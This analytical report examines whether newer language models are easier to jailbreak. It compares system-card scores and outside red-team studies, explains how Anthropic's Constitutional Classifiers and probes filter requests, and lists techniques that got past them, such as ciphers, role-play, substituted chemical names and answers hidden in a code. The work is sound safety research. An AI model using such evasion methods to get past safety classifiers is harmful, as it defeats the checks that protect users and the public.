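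Comparisons between scores from different system cards are much less reliable, even for the same model. In April 2026, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.979 on difficult requests for help with violent wrongdoing. In July, it scored GPT-5.5 at 0.940 in the same category and GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.934. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's July score with GPT-5.5's April score would suggest a clear regression, but the two July scores are almost the same. OpenAI says its policies, graders and datasets change over time and warns against comparing scores from different tables.

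Columns within one table may not be fully comparable either. The July scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match the April scores to the third decimal place in every category that both tables list, including hate, even though OpenAI merged its harassment test into the hate test between the two cards. OpenAI appears to have reused the older models' scores and retested GPT-5.5. These tests use difficult requests rather than jailbreaks, but readers of the jailbreak results also have to work out when and how OpenAI tested each model.

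When OpenAI compares a new model with an older one, it generally tests the latest version of the older model, which may differ from the version it launched. If OpenAI has made the older model more resistant to jailbreaks since launch, the reported gain will be smaller than the gain between the two launches. One name can also refer to two versions in use at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol from the July version that stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A claim that a new model is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore unclear unless OpenAI states which version it tested.

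A developer's comparison of its own models does not show how they rank against competitors' models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* contrasts Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which gives attack success over campaigns of 200 attempts, with OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports resistance to attempted jailbreaks. Comparing the two figures directly would make Claude look weaker because its test was harder. OpenAI's later curves, which show resistance at several attack budgets, are closer to Anthropic's approach, but each company still uses its own attackers, requests and judges.

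## Newer releases that were easier to jailbreak

Developers choose which comparisons go into a system card, so the clearest reports of newer models being easier to jailbreak have come from outsiders. In the best-supported report, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about three times as often as Fable 5 under the same kinds of attack, although the testers used a different attacking model for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a test by the AI data company Appen. Which of GPT-5 and GPT-4o did better in Appen's test depends on whether a "mildly harmful" answer counts as a failure. A widely quoted comparison of the same two models by the security firm SPLX is too poorly documented to settle the question.

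### Claude Fable 5.1 and its predecessor

On 15 June 2026, *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), announced a test of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Nicola Franco led the work at the institute's AI Security Lab, and his team later added Fable 5.1 and replaced the test's judges.

The team started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attacking model with its refusals removed turned each request into attack prompts, and an automated scorer flagged any answer that looked harmful. Five frontier models then judged the flagged answers, and the team counted an attack as successful only if at least four agreed.

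Only two of the four kinds of attack can be used to compare all three models. One is tree search, in which the attacking model develops several rewrites of a request over up to three rounds, and the other is a single persuasive message. The team tried both on every request, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model.

The other two attacks were PAIR and a set of static disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces. The disguises worked 80 times in about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04%). A software bug stopped the PAIR test on Fable 5 about halfway through. The team did not run the disguises on Fable 5.1 and abandoned the PAIR test on that model after running out of credit.

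| Measure (%) | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, tree search | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| ASR, persuasion | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| ASR, both attacks | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Harmful share of answers, tree search | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Harmful share of answers, persuasion | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

The last two columns show the change between generations, since Opus 4.8 belongs to the tier below. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 in nine of the ten categories and about the same in child safety. It also did worse than the older and less capable Opus 4.8 in seven categories.

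### Fewer refusals or weaker answers

With tree search, Fable 5.1 answered about 40% more of the prompts than Fable 5, and its answers were harmful about 24% more often, so most of the increase in attack success rate (ASR) came from answering more prompts. When Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 answered, their answers were harmful almost equally often, so Fable 5's ASR in tree search was lower than Opus 4.8's almost entirely because it left more prompts unanswered.

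By contrast, Fable 5.1 answered about 30% more persuasion prompts than Fable 5, but the harmful share of its answers was nearly 14 times as high. Franco's team concludes that fewer refusals cannot explain the gap and that the model became easier to persuade.

That conclusion is probably right, but the figures do not prove it. Each model's harmful share covers only the prompts it answered, and Fable 5 may have left the most dangerous ones unanswered. The published rates imply that Fable 5 answered about 61 of every 100 persuasion prompts and Fable 5.1 about 80. If Fable 5.1 handled the 61 that Fable 5 answered exactly as Fable 5 did, it would have had to give harmful answers to more than a third of the other 19 to reach its overall ASR. This is possible but unlikely, because Opus 4.8 answered nearly all the persuasion prompts and only 3.1% of its answers were harmful.

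### The change of attacker

The team attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with Qwen3-32B, a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, but attacked Fable 5.1 with the newer Qwen3.8-27B. They therefore used the same attacker to compare tiers but different attackers to compare generations. If the newer Qwen writes better attacks, Fable 5.1 will look weaker than it is.

AI4I's researchers acknowledge the problem and give three reasons to think it can't explain the whole gap. They argue that a stronger attacker should help about equally with every attack, whereas the gap was 16-fold for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search among answered prompts. Neither number matches their own figures, which show tree-search rates of 9.7% and 12.1% among answered prompts, and a persuasion gap of 18-fold overall or 14-fold among answered prompts.

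A better writer would probably raise the success rate of persuasion attacks more than that of tree search, which is what the team found. A persuasion attack has one message in which to succeed, so the attacker's writing skill matters a great deal, while tree search can make up for a weak first draft by trying again.

The second reason is stronger. Under tree search, the attack success rate on child safety fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. A better attacker would not make a model safer, so something about the target must have changed too. But the improvement did not extend to persuasion, where successful attacks on child safety rose from 1 to 34. Across both attacks, Fable 5 failed 77 times in this category and Fable 5.1 failed 75 times. The team cites the fall under tree search as evidence that targeted repairs work, but the combined figures suggest that the weakness moved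 from one attack to the other.

The team notes that the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family, but small models have improved so quickly that size is a poor guide to skill across generations. The team has not run the newer Qwen against Fable 5, which would show how much of the rise came from the change of attacker. It claims only the direction of the change and calls the exact multiple uncertain. An 18-fold rise in successful persuasion is a lot to attribute to a newer attacker of about the same size, so Fable 5.1 is probably weaker than Fable 5, though nobody knows by how much.

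### The judges

Fable 5.1 had a higher ASR than Fable 5 under every judging standard. If one judge's vote is enough, the ASRs are 4.45% for Fable 5 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five judges must agree, they are 0.82% and 4.11%. The ratio between them rises from about two to five as the standard gets stricter, so Fable 5.1's failures were, if anything, more clear-cut.

The ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 is less stable. Opus 4.8 has the higher ASR when one or two judges' votes are enough (10.39% against 9.91% with one vote), but Fable 5.1 does when three or more judges must agree. Opus 4.8 gave many answers that only one or two judges considered harmful. The share of flagged answers that each judge confirmed ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 66.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

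The revised panel improved on the one in the study's first version, which needed only two of three votes to confirm an answer as harmful. One of the original judges confirmed 99–100% of what it saw, so in practice a vote from either of the others was enough. Replacing the panel reduced the number of answers counted as harmful across all attacks from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5.

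People have not checked the verdicts at scale, but the team read a small sample of persuasion cases in which all five judges had marked Fable 5.1's answer as a jailbreak. About a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted. In one, the model refused to help with what it called emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics "to recognise". The team counts such answers as jailbreaks, which is debatable in this case because a charity for abuse victims might publish a similar list. But removing a fifth of the successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 would still leave an ASR of about 6%, far above Fable 5's 0.4%.

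The tree-search increase is the less reliable of the two because the scorer also changed. The judges see only answers that the scorer has flagged. In Fable 5.1's tree-search round, the attacking model scored its own results, while a different model did the scoring in all the other rounds. The new scorer may have flagged more harmful answers or fewer. The tree-search increase was also small among answered prompts.

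### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Appen's test

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, Appen, February 2026) tested two generations of models on the same 726 attack prompts. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote the prompts, which asked for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and the other half combined text with an image, for example by putting the harmful words inside a picture. Human raters scored each answer from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), producing 82,256 ratings.

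The study reports that the attack success rate rose by 8 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by 10 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell by 7 points between two Mistral models and by 5 points between two Alibaba models. Later models usually resist fixed prompts better than earlier ones, so the rises are more surprising than the falls.

The main text reports that GPT's ASR on text-only prompts fell by 4 points, but it also gives that ASR as 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.262 for GPT-5, a rise of 22 points. The 0.043 is almost certainly an error. The appendix lists 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for GPT-5, which fits the 4-point fall, and its figures for the other first-round models also fit the first-round averages in the main text.

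In the appendix figures, GPT-5 resisted text-only jailbreaks slightly better than GPT-4o, and the whole increase in attack success rate came from prompts with images, where it rose from 9% to 27%. For Claude, the rate rose on both kinds of prompt, from 12% to 20% on text alone and from 5% to 19% with images.

Ford's team counts an attack as successful if the answer is rated "mildly harmful" or worse, and its scale defines mild harm as "minor, negligible impact". The appendix gives the number of ratings at each level, so readers can recalculate the results with a stricter standard.

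| Share of ratings (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least mildly harmful | 19.2 | 26.6 | 10.7 | 19.1 |
| At least moderately harmful | 15.2 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| At least very harmful | 9.4 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Stock refusals | 62.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 1.4 |
| At least mildly harmful, leaving out stock refusals | 51.8 | 26.7 | 12.2 | 19.4 |

The first row reproduces the study's ASRs except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the study puts at 9%.

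GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o only if the comparison includes mildly harmful answers. Appen's raters judged fewer of GPT-5's answers to be moderately harmful or worse, and only about a quarter as many to be extremely harmful. OpenAI designed safe completion to produce this pattern, and the ratings provide some independent support for OpenAI's claim that the method worked.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than its predecessor by every standard in the table. The gap shrinks from about 8 points to about 1 as the standard rises. Extremely harmful ratings, however, fell slightly, from 1.8% to 1.5%.

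Different people rated the two generations, which weakens every comparison between them. Seventeen raters scored the older models and 12 scored the newer ones, and the statistical analysis lists 29 participants, so apparently nobody took part in both rounds. If the second group was quicker to call an answer mildly harmful, the newer models would look worse even if their answers were no more harmful. Raters disagreed most often about the boundary between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful. The fall in ASR for the Mistral and Alibaba models suggests that the second group was not harsher in general, but it could have been harsher on the borderline answers that GPT-5 and Claude gave more often.

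### How refusals changed in Appen's test

GPT-4o gave a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that" to 63% of the attacks, and GPT-5 did so for 0.4%. The difference was largest for prompts with images. GPT-4o's chance of giving a stock refusal, as estimated with the study's statistical model, was 83% with an image and 40% without one. GPT-5's poorer score with images therefore coincides with the near disappearance of stock refusals, which GPT-4o gave to most attacks with images.

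When GPT-4o answered, raters called the answer harmful about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for GPT-5. As with Fable 5, much of the older model's protection came from refusing. However, the two figures are not quite comparable, because a GPT-5 answer that politely declines, explains why and suggests something safer does not count as a stock refusal. GPT-5 therefore probably refused far more than 0.4% of the prompts.

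Refusal rates do not explain the newer Claude model's higher ASR. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave stock refusals to 13% of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 1%, but the newer model's ASR is still 7 points higher when these refusals are excluded. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low ASRs to its having the highest refusal rates in both rounds, but their table shows that GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's models refused much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

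### SPLX's scores for GPT-5

SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) appeared on 8 August, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5, and concluded that GPT-4o was more robust. SPLX sells defences to companies that use AI, including software that strengthens system prompts. It ran more than 1,000 attacks on each model with no system prompt, with a basic safety prompt and with a prompt from its own product. Higher scores are better.

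| System prompt | Model | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| None | GPT-5 | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| Basic | GPT-4o | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| Basic | GPT-5 | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| SPLX's | GPT-4o | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |
| SPLX's | GPT-5 | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |

These scores only partly measure jailbreak resistance. The security score combines jailbreaks with prompt injection and access to sensitive data, and the safety score covers harmful content. Business alignment includes staying on topic and not recommending competitors, but a model with no system prompt hasn't been told its topic or competitors. The overall score also includes hallucination, where GPT-5 scored 100 with either prompt.

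Some of the scores are hard to believe. Adding a basic safety prompt cut GPT-4o's security score from 82 to 52 but raised GPT-5's from 2 to 43. SPLX's own prompt raised two of GPT-5's category scores by 12 and 24 points and lowered one by less than 6, yet the model's overall score fell. SPLX does not explain how it combined the scores, who or what judged the answers, or whether it tested GPT-5's fast model or its thinking model.

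Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* reports that attacks on GPT-5 without a system prompt succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. These figures are 100 minus the overall scores, so they include failures that have nothing to do with harmful answers. The article also reports that the security company NeuralTrust used a story told over several messages to get GPT-5 to describe how to make a Molotov cocktail. NeuralTrust's demonstration did not include GPT-4o, so it does not show that GPT-5 was easier to jailbreak.

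GPT-5's fast model had scored about the same as GPT-4o on OpenAI's own jailbreak test, but SPLX's claim could still be true of attacks that the test left out. One of SPLX's examples was a request broken up with punctuation and presented as a decoding puzzle. But SPLX's scores are weak evidence of a general decline, because they are undocumented and the company published them alongside an advertisement for the remedy it sells.

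### Why a newer release can be weaker

The best-supported explanation is that developers train newer models to refuse less, because customers complain about refusals. Each of the two better-documented comparisons includes a model that refused many fewer requests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the FORTRESS test followed the same pattern. But reducing refusals does not have to make a model easier to jailbreak. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra refused less than GPT-5.5 Thinking and was also harder to jailbreak.

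Some of Fable 5's empty replies may have been classifier blocks rather than refusals by the model. Franco's team treats an empty reply as the model declining to engage, but a model that declines usually writes a sentence or two. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models and says its classifiers may change in response to feedback. If Anthropic loosened them between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the newer release would answer more attack prompts even if the underlying model was no more willing to help. Neither Anthropic nor Franco's team has reported whether this happened.

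Another explanation is that developers concentrate on the dangers they consider most serious and let defences weaken in other areas. In cybersecurity, the two attacks succeeded 134 times on Opus 4.8, 4 times on Fable 5 and 17 times on Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 kept most of the improvement. Fraud, scams and social engineering without malware are outside the scope of the cyber classifiers, although separate classifiers cover some of these subjects. OpenAI's launch tests of GPT-5's fast model were similarly uneven across subjects. These patterns fit a shift in priorities, but the evidence is indirect, and no developer has said that it accepted a weaker defence in one area to strengthen another.

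Retraining may also have unintended side effects, because training a model to be more helpful or to write better code changes the same weights that hold its safety training. The persuasion result for Fable 5.1 could be an example, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to want a model that is easier to persuade. Testing this would require versions of the model from before and after a particular stage of training, which only the developer has. Ford's team says it cannot trace a change in behaviour to any particular training method by testing through an API.

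Fixes to an old model may also fail to carry over to the new one. Within days of GPT-5's release, CyberScoop reported that researchers had found weaknesses in it that were already known and patched in older models. GPT-4o had been available for 15 months by then, so any fixes made since its launch would put GPT-5 at a disadvantage in a first-week comparison.

In SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025), security executive Maor Volokh of Noma Security blames a competitive "race to the bottom" in which developers release models too quickly to secure them. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd expects models to improve in some areas and regress in others, which matches the mixed results for Fable 5.1. Volokh offers no data for his claim, and none of these tests compares models released quickly with models that developers spent longer on.

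## Telling the model's training apart from the classifiers around it

Some of the empty replies that AI4I's researchers got from Claude Fable 5 may have come from the classifiers around the model rather than the model itself. The distinction matters for comparing releases because a developer can change a classifier without changing the model, and a classifier usually guards only a few subjects. In the clearest published test, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model's safety training stopped about one attack in seven, and classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest. Attacking the finished product shows only the combined result, so a system can look safer from one release to the next while the model inside it becomes easier to jailbreak.

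### How a classifier learns what to block

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they are built from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

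A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has not trained to refuse, then writes large numbers of requests and answers, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden. The team translates and rewords these examples, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and has the helpful-only model invent further attacks. It also adds harmless text from contractors so that the training data includes plenty of ordinary use. Finally, it trains a language model on all these examples to classify text as allowed or forbidden. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the rules and generate new examples without retraining the model that talks to users.

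The input classifier scores the user's message. The output classifier scores the answer while the main model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that estimate crosses a threshold. Sharma's team trains the output classifier by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

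Here *y* is 1 if the full answer of *T* tokens is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the classifier's estimate of *y* after the first *T′* tokens. L_BCE grows as *p* moves away from *y*. L_NTP is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

Harmful answers often begin harmlessly, but this formula penalises the classifier for scoring the opening as harmless. Sharma's team reduced the problem by gradually replacing the current estimate with the highest one so far. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later trained a classifier that needs less computation and gives most weight to the points it scores as most likely to be harmful. It also averages its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word does not get a whole answer flagged.

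### What classifiers cost, and why they cover few subjects

Classifiers use computing power and block some innocent users. An early prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing the paper, notes that this rise was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise among users asking about chemistry.

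Each additional subject needs its own rules and examples, and introduces new errors. When Sharma's team applied the improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. That is more than four times the figure for chemical weapons alone, although the paper defines the two measures slightly differently.

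The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that subjects with few innocent uses may be easier to defend without harming legitimate users. Few people have an honest reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, whereas network administrators routinely ask how to scan for weak passwords. AISI also notes that some extra monitors cover only one kind of misuse, which helps to explain why its testers needed much longer to jailbreak the same model on biology than on other subjects.

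### The same model with and without classifiers

Sharma and colleagues ran two tests with and without the classifiers. In the first, they sent four configurations a random 10% of the prompts that outsiders had sent while attacking the prototype. They counted an answer as harmful if it had at least half the relevant detail that a helpful-only model would give.

| Configuration | Attack success rate (%) |
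|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16 |
| Safety-trained model | about 14 |
| Safety-trained model with input classifier | 2 |
| Safety-trained model with both classifiers | 0.5 |

The classifiers removed almost all the successful attacks that safety training had left. The first two figures are low probably because the attackers reworded many of their requests until they were no longer really harmful, so even a model without safeguards gave little of the answer to the original request. None of the four configurations puts a helpful-only model behind classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show whether safety training still adds anything once the classifiers are in place.

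To avoid the problem of watered-down requests, Sharma's team generated jailbreak attempts on ten questions about chemical weapons for the second test and discarded any that failed against a helpful-only model. On the attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, the safety-trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

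In both tests, safety training stopped only roughly one in seven or eight of the attacks that worked on the helpful-only model. But the prompts in both tests were already disguised, and safety training works much better against plain requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a model from 2024, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off suggest that training may now account for a larger share of jailbreak resistance.

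### Human attackers and later versions

Sharma's team also paid outsiders to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a single method that would get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports succeeded, even when the answers needed only half the detail of those from a helpful-only model. The best reports often exploited the automated grader, for instance by producing very long answers that happened to match many of its criteria.

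Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, but no report contained answers to more than five at full detail.

Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. Participants had an automated grader to check their answers, which a real attacker would lack, and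 Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. The challenge had no version without classifiers, so its results don't show how much of the system's resistance came from the classifiers and how much from the model's training.

In further testing, Anthropic found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, or have the model answer in a code that only someone who had seen the question could understand. An output classifier that checked only the answer could miss that code. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the question.

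They then made the system cheaper. In the final design, a linear probe checks every exchange. The probe is a very simple classifier that scores the main model's own internal activity, which the computer has already calculated, so it costs almost nothing to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

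Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack each version. The table counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards. This measure partly addresses Willison's objection.

| Version | Model it guarded | High-risk jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
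| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The fall in cost is much better established than the fall in jailbreaks. If the newest version were as easy to jailbreak as the oldest, attackers would find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about one time in nine. Cunningham's paper compares the newest version's refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which gives a sevenfold fall, but the rate fell by only about a third in the paper's own like-for-like table.

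These figures also don't isolate the effect of the classifiers, because the guarded model changed too. Cunningham's team argues that this matters little, since the 2025 paper found that classifiers account for most of a system's resistance. But that finding came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may not hold for Sonnet 4.5. The team also changed the questions and the prize structure partway through.

No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two versions. Experts working outside the programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the two-stage version as the finished system and gives only the programme's result.

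Probes also make it harder to separate the model from its classifiers. A probe trained on Sonnet 4.5's internal activity will not work on a different model, so a tester cannot compare two generations using the same probe. Like Anthropic, OpenAI trains and deploys monitors that use a model's internal activity to interrupt violations in real time, according to its *Research and releases*.

### A safer system around a weaker model

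If every harmful answer has to get past the classifiers, the attack success rate (ASR) of the whole system is

$$ASR_{\text{system}} = ASR_{\text{model}} \times (1 - c)$$

where *c* is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifiers catch. The following numbers are invented. A developer sends the same 1,000 attacks to two releases, and improves its classifiers between them.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 |
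|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers with classifiers off | 200 | 300 |
| Harmful answers the classifiers catch | 100 | 270 |
| Harmful answers that reach the attacker | 100 | 30 |
| Model's own ASR | 20% | 30% |
| System's ASR | 10% | 3% |

The system's ASR falls by 70% because better classifiers more than make up for the new model, which gives harmful answers 50% more often than the old one. With the old classifiers, which caught half of the attacks that succeeded against the model, the new model would have had a system ASR of about 15%.

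A customer who asks only about subjects that the classifiers cover is better off with Release 2. If the classifiers cover only biology, and the model is equally weak on other subjects, an attacker who wants help with fraud succeeds 30% of the time instead of 20%. The model's weakness also matters if someone finds a reliable way past the classifiers, or if the developer sells the model through an interface without them.

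The formula treats *c* as fixed, but *c* depends on which attacks succeed against the model. It can therefore fall when the model becomes more capable and the classifier does not.

### Designs that separate the layers

The most direct method is to run the same attacks with the classifiers on and off, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, where they control any added classifier, but for closed models they need the developer's help. OpenAI has helped AISI by building custom configurations for its testers. AISI found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems, and OpenAI used them to measure and improve those monitors. However, AISI's published times are for whole systems.

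An outsider can estimate the classifiers' effect without the developer's help by comparing subjects that the classifiers cover with subjects that they don't. For example, if the ASR falls between two releases by 30 points on biology, which is covered, and by 5 points on fraud, which isn't, the classifiers account for about 25 of the 30 points, assuming that training improved equally on both subjects. That assumption is weak because developers also concentrate safety training on the subjects they fear most. With its classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better on biology than on cyberattacks, so training alone can produce a gap between subjects. Outsiders may also not know exactly which subjects a classifier covers.

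Testers can also attack the same model in two products. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be a natural pair, but most outsiders cannot use Mythos 5. Anyone can compare a chat app with an API, as long as both run the same version of the model and the tester gives the API a system prompt equivalent to the app's.

The replies may also show which layer acted. A classifier may leave a fixed notice, an empty reply or an answer that breaks off mid-sentence. If a service marks its blocks, as Anthropic does when Fable 5's classifiers intervene, testers can count them separately from the model's own refusals, but they still can't tell what the model would have answered.

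In the invented example, suppose that the classifiers on Release 2 block 600 of the 1,000 attacks, the model refuses 370 and the other 30 succeed. The tester knows only that the model's own ASR is between 3%, if it would have refused everything blocked, and 63%, if it would have answered all of it. For Release 1, with 250 attacks blocked and 100 successful, the range is 10% to 35%. Because the ranges overlap, the tester cannot tell that the model got worse. The range widens as the classifiers block more attacks, so outsiders learn less about the model itself.

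Testers can also put a harmless question inside a known jailbreak. If the system refuses, it is probably reacting to the style of the prompt, as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023 when it refused to add 1 and 1, but either a classifier or overcautious training could cause that refusal. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) describes an earlier research group that used differences in response time to infer that several commercial chatbots screened both requests and answers. Timing can reveal that a filter exists, but not how many attacks it stopped.

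### The four-checkpoint study

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, at the Technical University of Berlin, tried to find out where a system's defences fail. They divided the defences into four checkpoints. Two check the request, for wording that looks harmful and for harmful intent, and two check the answer, for harmful wording and for harmful uses. They then devised 13 ways of disguising a request, each meant to get past one checkpoint.

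They applied the disguises to 81 harmful requests and sent the results to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 3,312 tests. A language model graded each answer from 0 (full refusal) to 3 (full compliance). The weighted ASR gives partial credit, so an answer graded 1 counts as a third of a success. The table shows the weighted ASR, followed by the percentage of fully compliant answers in brackets.

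| Disguise aimed at | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7 (2) | 7 (2) | 21 (11) |
| Wording of the request | 10 (3) | 8 (3) | 22 (12) |
| Intent of the request | 62 (7) | 45 (3) | 72 (33) |
| Wording of the answer | 87 (61) | 51 (24) | 78 (34) |
| Uses of the answer | 82 (47) | 80 (39) | 78 (33) |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's results don't establish their conclusion that defences on the answer are the weakest, because the attacks aimed at the answer also gave the model an innocent-sounding reason for the request, as the attacks on intent did. The high rates in the last two rows therefore reflect at least two disguises combined, as the researchers acknowledge. A fairer test would include attacks that disguise the answer without giving an innocent-sounding reason.

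Asking Claude for the answer as a comparison table, on top of giving an innocent reason, had a weighted ASR of 24%, lower than any of the four innocent reasons alone. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju attribute Claude's resistance to better screening of the answer's wording. The model may instead have recognised the unusual format as a trick and refused, with no filter involved. The study recorded only the replies, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

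The grading adds to the uncertainty. Some attacks aimed at the uses of an answer turned a request for instructions into a question about how investigators detect the crime. The grader was given the category of harm but not the original request, so it could not check whether the answer would have helped with that request. The weighted score also counts partial answers as partial failures, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the safe part of an answer. That may explain why GPT-5 scored 62% against disguised intent but complied fully only 7% of the time. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models under test, although it agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 answers.

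Probably few of the attacks met specialised classifiers, because most of the 81 requests concerned hate speech, fraud, misinformation and similar subjects, and only four fell under violence and weapons. The study can show which kinds of disguise each model handles badly. Misspelled requests, for example, did slightly worse than plain ones on all three models. The study cannot show whether a failure came from training or from a classifier, and the researchers call the four checkpoints a useful abstraction, not a description of how the systems work inside. It also cannot show a trend, because it tested only one release from each developer.

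### What the published trends measure

Few published trends isolate the model. The table sorts the main results by what the attacks had to get past.

| Result | What the attackers faced |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts, GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 | The model, with production safeguards off |
| MLCommons' tests of open-weight models | The model, plus any filters the host added |
| Sharma and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The model and the full system, measured separately |
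| Cunningham and colleagues, four versions | The system, with both the model and the classifiers changing |
| AISI's expert times and FAR.AI's costs | The deployed system |
| AI4I's tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | The deployed system, with blocks and refusals counted together |
| Cisco's tests of closed models | Mainly the model, but some cloud providers add filters |
| OpenAI's 2025 jailbreak scores for GPT-5 | Not specified |
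| Shen and colleagues' GPT-3.5 snapshots | Not known, because OpenAI did not explain the change |
| Appen's tests through APIs | The model and whatever safeguards the API included |

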